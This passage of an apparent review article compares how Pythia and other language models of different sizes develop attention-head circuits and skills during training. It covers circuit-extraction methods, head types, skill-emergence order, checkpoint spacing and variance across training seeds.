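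Each try tests the candidate circuit's faithfulness by running the model on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and about −4 on the corrupted one. A circuit passes if the difference is still at least 3.2, even though 95% or more of the edges now carry information that favours "John". A circuit that passes is nearly enough to do the task, but other sets of edges might also pass. The circuit may also leave out something relevant, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a definitive way to check for that.

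### Four tasks in the Pythia suite

| Task | Clean prompt and correct continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt | Measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "... John gave a drink to": Mary | Mary gives the drink | Logit difference | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't": he | A woman's name replaces the man's | Logit difference | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17": 33 or higher | The first year ends in 01 | Probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones | 200 |
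| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet": are | "Key" replaces "keys" | Probability of agreeing verbs minus that of the others | 200 |

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on these tasks in every size from 70M to 12B. They searched for circuits at every checkpoint of the models from 70M to 2.8B, but did not search the 6.9B and 12B models because of the compute required.

All the models except the 70M finished training at about the same level of performance, as expected, since the team had picked tasks that small models can learn. More surprisingly, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner beyond a certain size. On the pronoun task, every model above 70M learned at roughly the same rate. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the learning curves of the 6.9B and 12B models looked more like the 160M's. Accuracy on four public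 question sets, including school science exams, showed a similar ceiling.

The team then asked whether the timing depended on particular types of attention head. Earlier research had defined these types and a score for each.

| Type of head | What it does | When it appears in Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
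| Successor | Raises the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At about the same time; the behaviour later weakens |
| Name-mover | Attends to the correct name and copies it to the output | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of an earlier word that the model is already predicting strongly | Over the same period, at speeds and strengths that vary by model |

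The induction heads form at a time consistent with an earlier Anthropic study, which found that they form after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models learn the greater-than task immediately after the induction heads form, and they learn the indirect-object task when the name-mover heads form or just after. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly these heads can form may limit how early even a large model learns the tasks.

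The timing matches only approximately. Pythia's checkpoints at this stage are about 2 billion tokens apart, so two heads that seem to appear together may have formed up to 2 billion tokens apart. The range for name-mover heads also allows a fourfold difference in timing. Tigges and colleagues connect their result to a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. If that is right, the timing may match across sizes because the Pythia models were trained on the same data, and sizes trained on different data might not match.

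### Heads that change while the algorithm stays

The attention heads that perform a task can change during training. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was showing more of it. Performance hardly changed. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one, may partly explain this, but they did not test it.

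To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they analysed the indirect-object circuit of the finished 160M model by hand. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads, and in larger models also duplicate-token heads, register that "John" has occurred before.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the subject, the repeated name) pass this on to the final position, which steers the name-movers away from "John".
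3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The team measured each step with path patching. This means replacing a head's output with its value from the altered prompt, but letting the change reach the rest of the model only through a chosen set of later heads. For the second step, the measure is

share explained = effect of the S-inhibition heads on the name-movers ÷ effect of all earlier heads on the name-movers

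The name-mover and copy-suppression heads explained more than 70% of the direct effect on the output. The shares explained at the circuit's two earlier steps were generally above 50%. The team checked every checkpoint of the 160M model after the circuit had formed, and about a third of such checkpoints for the other models up to 2.8B. None of the shares changed dramatically when individual heads changed function.

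The number of components in a circuit tends to grow with the model, because several heads of one type perform the same function together. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of components in each model's circuits over training and correlated that average with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for the indirect-object and agreement tasks, and 0.6 for pronouns. With only six models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant. The averages also include circuits from the earliest checkpoints, which the team describes as generally not meaningful. The number of available heads does not rise steadily with parameter count either, since Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 1.0B has 128. The growth is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the head types recur.

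### Different circuits for the same mechanism

Tigges and colleagues extracted one circuit per task at each checkpoint and measured how many components it shared with the circuits from earlier checkpoints. A drop in overlap could mean that the model had changed, or just that the search had picked different components that would work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how often the search does this in five fully trained Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters.

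Their main task was pure copying. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. An induction circuit can solve this. The team varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training text, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them. For each condition, they drew three fresh sets of words and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75 circuits.

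They used ACDC, which is slower than EAP-IG and tests edges directly. It removes an edge if sending the corrupted activation along it barely changes the model's output. Extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours. At that rate, the roughly 3,700 circuits of the 2024 study would have taken around 36,000 GPU hours.

The circuits for rare and common words differed, but two circuits for the same frequency band differed almost as much. Overlap here means the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that occur in either. It averaged 0.80 within a band and 0.76 between bands in Pythia 70M, and 0.39 and 0.37 in the 1.4B model. Only 21 to 27% of the 1.4B model's edges appeared in all three extractions for a band, yet a circuit from one extraction worked just as well on the prompts used for another.

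The team then tested whether edges found in only one condition helped that condition more than the others. They added these edges to the ones that all five conditions shared and measured accuracy on every condition. The edges helped the other conditions 81 to 97% as much as their own. In every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered essentially all of the full circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization", meaning that the circuits look specialised but do the same thing.

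A method that never detects real differences would give the same result, so the team checked for that. They trained tiny transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized pair. The first token determined which rule applied. In six of these models, direct tests confirmed that the rules used different groups of components. The method then found little overlap between the two circuits (0.21), and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that it can detect a sharp split, though a pretrained model may contain subtler ones. The method also makes one decision per edge for the whole prompt, so it would miss circuits that use the same edge at different positions.

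A smaller repeat of the experiment, using subject-verb agreement, gave a similar result, with 94 to 99% transfer. In the copying task, circuits for rare words were systematically larger in the models above 70M parameters, but this pattern did not appear in the agreement task.

These results weaken some of the 2024 findings more than others. Changes in circuit overlap between checkpoints are hard to interpret without repeated extractions at each checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues reported that larger models have more stable circuits over training, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues found that repeated extractions agree less in larger models. The claim about stability is therefore uncertain, although the two results may differ because the first study counted components and the second counted edges. The evidence that heads change function is stronger because it uses each head's behaviour score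 as well as its membership of a circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also criticise the earlier work for comparing circuits at the level of whole heads. Evaluations that keep a selected head usually keep all of its outgoing connections, including ones that the search rejected. For the edges common to all five conditions, keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia 70M and by 85 in Pythia 1.4B. The criticism applies more to how Tigges and colleagues compared circuits than to their 80% test, which they describe as corrupting individual edges.

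EAP-IG did badly on the copying task. In the models from 160M up, its circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy at sizes where ACDC's recovered 79 to 99%. This doesn't contradict the 80% figure from 2024, because the copying test is harder. It requires the right word to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, while the indirect-object score depends only on the gap between two names.

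Statistics that pool several model sizes can also mislead. Two circuit measures had a correlation of 0.96 when all five models were pooled, but about 0.01 within individual models. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the 2024 study among those at risk of this error. The risk applies to relations between two properties of a circuit, but not to the relation between circuit size and model size, which can only be studied by comparing models.

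The two studies support each other on the mechanism. The edges shared by all five conditions contain a disproportionate number of the induction circuit's heads. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were among the shared components.

### An early stage that the final circuit hides

Tigges and colleagues started measuring the three-step algorithm only once all its head types were present. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the period before that and found that Pythia models first get worse at the indirect-object task. When the only options are the two names, accuracy drops early in training to around 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and then recovers to nearly 100%. The 160M model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling meanwhile, so the drop doesn't show up in the loss. The failure is only in which name scores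 higher, since at the low point the 160M model's most probable next word is neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to the order in which two mechanisms develop. Some heads already copy the repeated name to the output, while the head that will later suppress this name is almost inactive. They tested this explanation in three models.

| | 160M | 410M | 1.0B |
|---|---|---|---|
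| Step with the lowest accuracy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy at that step | 32% | 29% | 36% |
| Heads selected as copying heads | 21 of 144 | 17 of 384 | 22 of 128 |
| Gain in logit difference from neutralizing them | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the repeated name, at that step and at the end | 0.9%, 93% | 6%, 34% | 1.4%, 53% |
| Share of the eventual improvement from transplanting that head | 35% | 68% | 41% |
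| Accuracy after the transplant | 69% | 89% | 81% |

The researchers neutralized the copying heads by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. They had chosen the heads using separate prompts, so the selection does not explain the gains. In another test, they changed only the name that these heads read at its first mention. The heads then supported the new name, which is strong evidence that they copy whichever name is there.

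For the transplant, they copied the finished model's weights for the suppressing head into the same head of the early model at the low point, and left the rest unchanged. This one head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. The head isn't the whole mechanism, though, because accuracy in the finished models stays between 78 and 99% when the head's average output replaces its normal output. The result also fits a 2024 finding by Tigges and colleagues that copy-suppression heads in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's score. In GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described the indirect-object circuit, such heads make the answer worse.

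Dahiya and Blondin ran a broader replacement experiment at five sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B and 1.4B. In the original run, they replaced the output of the first layer's MLP with its output from a matching prompt without the repetition. At the low point, this improved the logit difference in all five models. The experiment shows that the repetition does harm early on at all five sizes, but not which heads are responsible. Pythia's parallel design limits it further, because the first MLP's output at each position depends only on the token there. The replacement therefore changes part of what later layers receive about a name, and any comparison between the two mentions has to happen after that.

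The interventions differed in the larger models. At 2.8B, changing the second "John" in the prompt to a third name raised the logit difference by 0.46 at the early checkpoint and lowered it by 4.08 at the end of training. Replacing the residual stream at the second mention across several layers produced the same reversal, from +0.84 to −4.12 at 6.9B and from +0.43 to −3.96 at 12B. The state at that position thus goes from harmful to essential during training. In the 160M model, however, a random vector of the same length had almost the same effect as activations from a matching prompt, so the intervention shows where the important information is but reveals little about what it consists of.

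An early-to-late reversal also occurred in two GPT-2 models from Stanford and in the first-generation OLMo 1B. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models share the same copying and suppressing heads.

The 1.0B model's larger size may not be why it reaches its low point sooner than the official 160M. A separately trained 160M model, with checkpoints every 50 steps, reached its low point at step 2,850, which is 850 steps later than the official 160M. That gap between two models of the same size is nearly as large as the gap between the official 160M and the 1.0B.

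### The same ability with different heads

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared attention heads in Pythia 410M and in Pythia 14M, a model smaller than any in the original suite. They studied words with more than one meaning, such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's internal representations of the word in two such sentences, and used it to predict how closely related people had judged the two uses to be. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the human ratings for the 14M model, 52% for the 410M, and 60% for the 6.9B, the best Pythia model on this measure.

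They then looked for heads that attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning, and whose attention to that word rose with performance during training. Two heads in layer 3 of the 14M model stood out. Performance changed sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in both models, roughly when Tigges and colleagues saw their head types appear.

The two models differed when Rivière and Trott changed the sentences. In the original sentences, the informative word always comes directly before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous word would look as if it were resolving the ambiguity. They therefore inserted filler, as in "friendly sort of lamb", and also tried sentences in which a verb settles the meaning. One of the 14M model's two heads just attended to the word before the noun. The other still attended to the informative word when filler was added, but neither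 head worked across parts of speech. Several heads in the 410M model attended to the informative word in all these cases.

To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers set the weights that control their attention to zero. In the 14M model, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the original performance than doing the same to control heads. In the 410M model, the difference was below one point on average, and there was no difference in the layer with the best representations. This contrast is partly due to the number of heads, since the larger model has 384 and the smaller has 24, and several of the 384 may do overlapping work. So the 410M model has heads that look more like general disambiguation heads, but there is much less evidence that it depends on any one of them.

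As in Pythia 160M, importance shifted from one head to another during training. Disabling one of the two layer-3 heads did more damage early on, while disabling the other did more damage later, a pattern Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Across nine repeated runs of the 14M model, the important head formed in layer 3 in about half and in layer 4 in the rest.

### Does the same algorithm recur at every size?

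Tigges and colleagues claim that studying smaller models can sometimes provide insights that apply to larger ones. This is a weaker claim than saying that models of every size use the same algorithm. Their evidence for a shared algorithm comes only from the indirect-object task, in models from 160M to 2.8B parameters. They left out the 70M model because it doesn't learn the task.

| Study | Sizes with evidence about particular heads or edges | Sizes with coarser evidence only |
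|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 70M to 2.8B | 6.9B and 12B (task performance) |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | 70M to 1.4B | None |
| Dahiya and Blondin | 160M, 410M and 1.0B | 70M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B (changed prompts or activations) |
| Rivière and Trott | 14M and 410M | Other sizes up to 12B (task performance and attention) |

The choice of tasks favours agreement between sizes, because a comparison needs a task that the smallest model can do, and such a task may have only one or two workable solutions. A large model might use quite different methods for problems that small models cannot solve. Tigges and colleagues also think it very possible that more complex tasks, which allow a greater variety of solutions, would show other trends.

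Leaving out the two largest models matters because they did not follow the pattern on the indirect-object task, which they learned more slowly than the mid-sized models. None of these studies checked whether the largest models' circuits also differ. Dahiya and Blondin's experiments at 6.9B and 12B show that the second mention of the name matters in a similar way, but many different circuits could produce that result.

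The definition of "same algorithm" also partly determines the result. Tigges and colleagues looked for types of head that earlier research had defined, largely in GPT-2 Small. A head counted as a name-mover if its copying score exceeded 10%. For the first step of the algorithm, a head needed only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, followed by a check by hand. The team concedes that such thresholds can be arbitrary but argues that applying the same ones at every checkpoint makes the results comparable. It also argues that the explained shares would have fallen if unknown kinds of head had taken over, and the shares did not fall.

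That is a fair answer to the worry that the algorithm was replaced completely, but a weaker one to the worry that larger models add something. With an explained share of just over 50%, heads that fit none of the definitions account for nearly half of the effect at that step, and those heads could do different things in two models with the same share. The method did detect one difference between sizes, the lack of duplicate-token heads in the 160M model, but only because that type was already on the list. Rivière and Trott's results suggest that the choice of test sentences can also hide a difference. Heads in the 14M and 410M models looked alike on the original sentences, and only the altered ones showed that some of the larger model's heads had a broader function.

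The evidence is strongest for copying. The induction circuit recurs in Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B parameters, under two extraction methods and with inputs of very different frequency. For the indirect-object task, we can reasonably expect a Pythia model of up to 2.8B parameters to have name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads, but we can't predict which heads they will be or how many. Larger models can also be analysed, as Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2023 with a circuit in the 70B Chinchilla model, but cost is the main obstacle.

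## When models of different sizes learn the same things

Tracing a circuit takes a lot of computation, so most comparisons of learning across sizes use measures that need less, such as a model's predictions on ordinary text or its accuracy on short tests. This lets researchers include far more models and checkpoints. They mostly find that small and large models learn things in a similar order. Whether the models learn them at the same time depends on how researchers align the training runs.

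### Predictions for ordinary words

The broadest comparison of this kind is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). It covers over 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14M to 12B parameters, evaluated on more than 110,000 tokens of English. The models include transformers and two recurrent architectures, Mamba and RWKV, and were trained on either the Pile or OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

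Three simple heuristics explained up to 98% of the variance in how the models treated individual words. Take the word "tea" in "The nurse poured a cup of tea":

- *Unigram probability* is how common "tea" is in text overall, whatever comes before it.
- *N-gram probability* is how likely "tea" is after the few words just before it. With n = 3, the only context is "cup of".
- *Semantic similarity* is how close "tea" is in meaning to its context, including words that a short n-gram doesn't reach, such as "poured".

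Variance here measures how much a model's predictions differ from word to word:

share explained = 1 − (variance left over after using the heuristics ÷ total variance)

At the highest value, 98%, three numbers about each word are almost enough to reproduce the pattern of the model's predictions. The heuristics fit some checkpoints less well.

All the models went through the same phases, in which their predicted probabilities overfitted to n-gram probabilities, with n increasing during training. Since the pattern held despite differences in architecture, data and size, it is probably widespread. It is weak evidence about circuits, though, because Mamba and RWKV don't have the attention heads that make up a transformer's induction circuit, yet their predictions develop in the same way. An average over all words also gives very little weight to rare decisions, such as the choice between "John"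 and "Mary" in the indirect-object task.

### The order of skills

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the order in which ten models acquired 91 small skills. The models are four from Pythia (410M, 1.4B, 2.8B and 12B), three from OLMo 2 (1B, 7B and 13B), Olmo 3 7B, and two older 7B models from LLM360, Amber and Crystal.

Each skill is a short test with one exact answer. Fifty-three skills are simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple operations, such as the two needed to turn "run" into "RUNNING". A skill is considered to emerge at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeds 80%. Skills that never exceed 80% are tied for last in the order of emergence.

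Liu and colleagues then compared each pair of models by rank correlation, which is 1 if both acquired the skills in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 over the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, and multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite skill emerged no earlier than the simple skills it was built from. In three cases, the composite skill emerged before both simple skills, and all three involved picking out a first letter.

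The individual correlations suggest that size affects the order more than family does. The four 7B models come from three families and learned from different data, but their correlations with one another average 0.89. The correlations average only 0.82 among the four Pythia sizes, and the same among the three OLMo 2 sizes. OLMo 2 1B correlates more strongly with Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than with OLMo 2 13B (0.72).

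Ties for last place may explain part of the agreement between small models on the order in which they learn skills. Small models fail many tests, so two small models have many of the same skills tied at the end, while a larger model learns those skills at different points in training. The ties probably also raise the average agreement across all models, since accuracy on most tests that required reversing a word stayed near zero throughout training, which puts those skills last for nearly every model.

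For nine of the models, Liu and colleagues also averaged each task's activations at the position where the answer begins, using only prompts that the model got right. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves. The team used these similarities to predict the curve of a composite task it had left out, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. The predictions were much less accurate when based on simple tasks alone. Each prediction used data from only one model, so the result doesn't show that models of different sizes represent a task in the same way.

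### The output matrix at three sizes

Dates based on a model's answers also depend on its output matrix, which is still developing early in training. A token's score is the product of the final state *h* of the residual stream and that token's row *w* in the matrix, so between two checkpoints

change in score = (change in *h*) · *w* + *h* · (change in *w*) + (change in *h*) · (change in *w*)

Accuracy can therefore rise because the internal state has improved, because the matrix has, or because both have.

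He and colleagues tracked the matrix in Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B, and in OLMo 2 7B for comparison. For each model they fitted one sparse dictionary to the matrix at 32 checkpoints. They measured six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, such as how far the dictionary's directions rotated, and looked for the period when all six were high at once. To see how easily this could happen by chance, they shifted each measure in time independently. They also repeated the search on 400 random resamples of the dictionary features.

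| Model | Steps with the most coordinated change | Probability by chance | Resamples that gave the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia 1B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9,000 to 28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

In Pythia, this period runs from about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear within it, just after 2 billion tokens. The matrix also becomes organised by meaning around then. By step 1,000 in the 160M model, a simple classifier could recognise all 35 word categories the team tested, such as nouns for animals, from the matrix rows alone.

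Early in training, the internal states contain information that the output matrix does not yet turn into correct predictions. At step 512 of Pythia 6.9B, a classifier that read the final state could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. The 1B model had a similar gap.

The match between the three Pythia sizes is only approximate, because the candidate periods start at saved checkpoints that are about a factor of two apart. The models' different learning rates also complicate the comparison. When He and colleagues raised the learning rate of the output matrix fourfold in their 31M models, the typical dictionary feature peaked one checkpoint earlier. Pythia 160M has five times the peak learning rate of the 6.9B model, so its features might be expected to peak about one checkpoint earlier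 too. No such shift appeared, either because it was too small for the method to detect or because the 6.9B model's greater size made up for its lower learning rate.

Another apparent size effect in this experiment is less trustworthy. The share of dictionary features that were strong early and then faded was 43% in the 160M model, 24% in the 1B model, and almost none in the 6.9B model. But this share also depends on the dictionary's settings. In the 1B model, it fell from 41% to 24% when He and colleagues tripled the number of features, so they don't attribute the differences to the models alone.

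### Lining up two training runs

All Pythia models use the same batch size, so comparing them at the same step also compares them at the same number of tokens. Between families, the two comparisons can differ a lot. At step 5,000, OLMo 1B has trained on 10 billion tokens, while OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 1B active parameters out of 7B, has trained on 20 billion.

Comparing models at the same loss can give a different answer even within one suite. Suppose that a small and a large model both form induction heads at 2 billion tokens, and that their losses fall as follows:

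| Training tokens | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Which models have induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.0 | 4.6 | Neither |
| 2 billion | 4.4 | 4.0 | Both |
| 4 billion | 4.0 | 3.5 | Both |

Measured in training tokens, model size doesn't affect when induction heads form. But the large model reaches a loss of 4.2 at about 1.6 billion tokens and the small one at about 2.8 billion, and at that loss only the small model has induction heads. A researcher who compares models at equal loss would therefore report that large models form them late, while one who counts tokens per parameter would report that they form them early.

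All three descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different questions. Counting training tokens shows how much text a model needs before the heads form. Comparing models by loss shows whether they need the heads to predict text that well, and in this example they don't, since the large model reaches a loss of 4.2 without them.

Two of He and colleagues' 31M models show the same thing in practice, though they are the same size and differ only in the length of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. In both, the output matrix changed most at step 1,024, or about 2.1 billion tokens, although step 2,048 was almost tied in the run with the standard warm-up. At step 1,024, the loss was 0.52 lower with the shorter warm-up. Two runs can also differ in both the step and the loss at which the matrix changes most. When the output matrix's learning rate was four times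 the standard, the greatest change came at step 512, at a loss of 5.13. At a quarter of the standard rate, it came at step 2,048, at a loss of 3.72.

Loss also has practical limits as a measure. A small model may never reach the losses at which a large one learns its later skills. Loss per token isn't comparable between models with different tokenizers, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

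Some researchers use the fraction of training completed instead, which can reverse the order of events. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The test text was a series of random tokens, one of which occurred twice. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second occurrence, its attention to the token right after the first occurrence was at least 50 times a uniform baseline. The table shows when about two thirds of each model's final induction heads had passed this test.

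| Model | Step | Tokens | Fraction of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3,000 | 6 billion | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | 5,000 | 10 billion | 0.3% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 10,000 | 41 billion | 0.8% |

Pythia is first when measured in tokens and last when measured as a fraction of training, mainly because its run is at least ten times shorter than the others. These differences can't be effects of size, since all three models have about 1B active parameters. But the order could easily reverse in the same way between the sizes of a suite like Olmicro, whose larger models train for much longer. The final circuits have only three or four heads each, so a single head can change these times considerably.

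### Gaps between checkpoints

A study can only date an event to the interval between two checkpoints, and early in training that interval is often too long. OLMoE already had at least five induction heads at its first public checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed at any time before that.

Xu also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that direct much of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. In Pythia 1B, the induction heads and a first group of sinks both appeared at 6 billion tokens, but Xu sampled no checkpoints between steps 512 and 3,000, so one may have formed before the other. Pythia's public checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000 might show whether this happened.

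Liu and colleagues sampled about 20 checkpoints per model, from at most the first trillion training tokens. If these were evenly spaced, there was one every 15 billion tokens for Pythia and one every 50 billion for models trained on a trillion or more. At that spacing, all the types of attention head whose emergence Tigges and colleagues dated would have appeared within the first interval. Liu and colleagues' data can therefore show the order in which copying and arithmetic develop, but not the order of two skills that both develop early.

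For the output matrix, He and colleagues needed several checkpoints around step 1,000. They considered nine other sets of public checkpoints and rejected most of them at least partly for this reason:

- Olmo 3 has nothing between step 0 and step 1,000 of its first stage.
- The OpenLLaMA previews begin after step 1,000, and the first intermediate TinyLlama checkpoint is at step 5,000, or 10 billion tokens.
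- SmolLM3 has one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens.
- The original OLMo 7B has fewer early checkpoints than OLMo 2.

Other sets had different problems. Amber's checkpoints are numbered in sequence rather than by training step, and Crystal's training data mix code with ordinary text. As a result, most evidence about early learning at several sizes comes from Pythia and reflects one dataset and one data order.

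### Thresholds

Xu describes attention sinks as growing gradually in Pythia 1B and OLMoE but increasing sharply in OLMo 1B. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that count as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire run. Pythia's share rose from zero to 46% within its first 80 billion tokens. OLMo's transition looks sharper because it came late in training, when Xu's logarithmically spaced checkpoints were far apart.

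The threshold may make the change look more sudden than it was. A head counts as a sink once its attention to the first token is at least 30 times the baseline. If most heads approached that level slowly and together, they would all cross it between two consecutive checkpoints, and a gradual change would look like a jump. The average attention to the first token at each checkpoint would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

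A head can also fall below a threshold and remain useful. Xu found that the induction heads present when the circuit formed and those present at the end of training overlapped by only about a third. Three of Pythia's early induction heads had become attention sinks by the end of training, and removing them no longer affected copying. In OLMoE, one early induction head had switched to finding the previous occurrence of the current token, a step in the same circuit, and removing it still lowered accuracy. A count of heads above the threshold does not distinguish these two cases.

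How closely models seem to agree on skills depends on the threshold used to define emergence. The average correlation fell from 0.81 with a fixed threshold to 0.50 when Liu and colleagues instead defined emergence as reaching 80% of a model's own best score on a task. If a small model's best score is 20% and a large model's is 95%, the skill emerges at 16% accuracy in the small model and 76% in the large one, so the relative definition compares very different levels of ability. Liu and colleagues explain the drop in roughly this way, and it is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But under the fixed threshold, all the skills a model never learns tie for last place. The relative definition removes these ties, so the 0.81 may partly reflect agreement about what models fail to learn.

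A model can also pass a fixed threshold by luck when a test is short. Some of the logic tests have only 12 true-or-false questions, so a model that guesses has about a 2% chance of exceeding 80%. If its guesses at each checkpoint were independent, it would have about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in 20 checkpoints. When Liu and colleagues also tried requiring three successive checkpoints above 80%, the average correlation was 0.79, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the agreement.

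### How much of a layer a prediction needs

In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an MLP's output a model needs to keep its predictions roughly unchanged. They tested Pythia 70M, 160M and 410M, OLMo 1B, and three models that fill in a hidden word instead of predicting the next one: EuroBERT 210M, EuroBERT 610M and ModernCamemBERT. They used eight checkpoints and six layers of each model.

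For every layer and checkpoint, they split the MLP's output into a fixed number of components and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each. The weights had to keep this sum small:

change in predictions + 0.001 × sum of the weights

They then put the reduced output back into the model and measured its predictions on new text. Across the seven models, the median result kept 6.6% of the total possible weight and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Weights chosen to reproduce the MLP's output, regardless of its effect on predictions, kept 73%.

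Size appears to have a clear effect in the three Pythia models. The last column below is the median share multiplied by the number of components.

| Model | Layers | Components available | Median share kept | Equivalent number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 257 | 46.6% | 120 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 385 | 22.9% | 88 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 513 | 10.1% | 52 |

The larger models' predictions also stayed closer to the originals. However, the experiment reduces one MLP at a time, out of 6 in the smallest model and 24 in the largest, so each MLP may matter less in a deeper model. The result therefore doesn't establish that larger models pack what they need into fewer components. In the 410M model, the reduced output was typically almost as far from the original as a constant average would have been, so the model could nearly do without that MLP's usual output. The pattern also didn't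 fully repeat in EuroBERT. The 610M model needed a smaller share of components than the 210M model in 65% of matched comparisons, but its predictions changed less in only 21%.

Bernas and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish when anything first becomes sufficient, despite the question in their title. Their earliest checkpoint is step 1,000 for Pythia 70M and 160M and step 10,000 for the 410M. Step 1,000 falls within the period when the output matrix changes most in the Pythia sizes that He and colleagues tested, while step 10,000 comes well after it. The experiment could still compare sizes more fairly if it reduced the same fraction of layers in each model, for example one MLP in the 70M and four at once in the 410M.

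## Repeated and altered training runs

Most of the comparisons so far are between two single training runs, such as one 410M model and one 2.8B model. Changing the seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so a difference between two models of different sizes may be due to their seeds.

Suppose a team could train five models at each of two sizes and score some internal property of each, in percent:

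| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 41 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 42 | 42 |
| Large model | 43 | 40 | 46 | 42 | 44 | 43 |

A team with one run per size gets only one number from each row. The small model scores higher in 8 of the 25 possible pairs and ties in 2. The apparent gap can range from 5 points in the small model's favour to 7 points in the large model's, although the averages differ by only one point.

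This amount of spread is realistic. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1B models three times on the same data and found standard deviations of up to 2 points of benchmark accuracy. If both sizes vary by the same standard deviation, then

uncertainty of the gap = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ runs per size)

If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two sizes with one run each has a standard error of 2.8 points. Reducing that to half a point takes 32 runs per size. Single runs would be fairly safe for detecting a gap of 15 points, but not a gap of one or two. For most internal properties, nobody knows how much results vary between runs until someone repeats the training.

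### Fifty runs at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of the smaller Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M), adding 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each size now has ten runs, including the original. The new runs used the original settings and text, but each had new starting weights and a new data order. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents share a sequence.

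Most of the team's measurements were stable. Accuracy varied little between seeds, and larger models consistently did better on tasks that at least one model could do. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and it fell most in the smallest models. Because this drop recurred across seeds, it is much better evidence of a size effect than one run per size could give.

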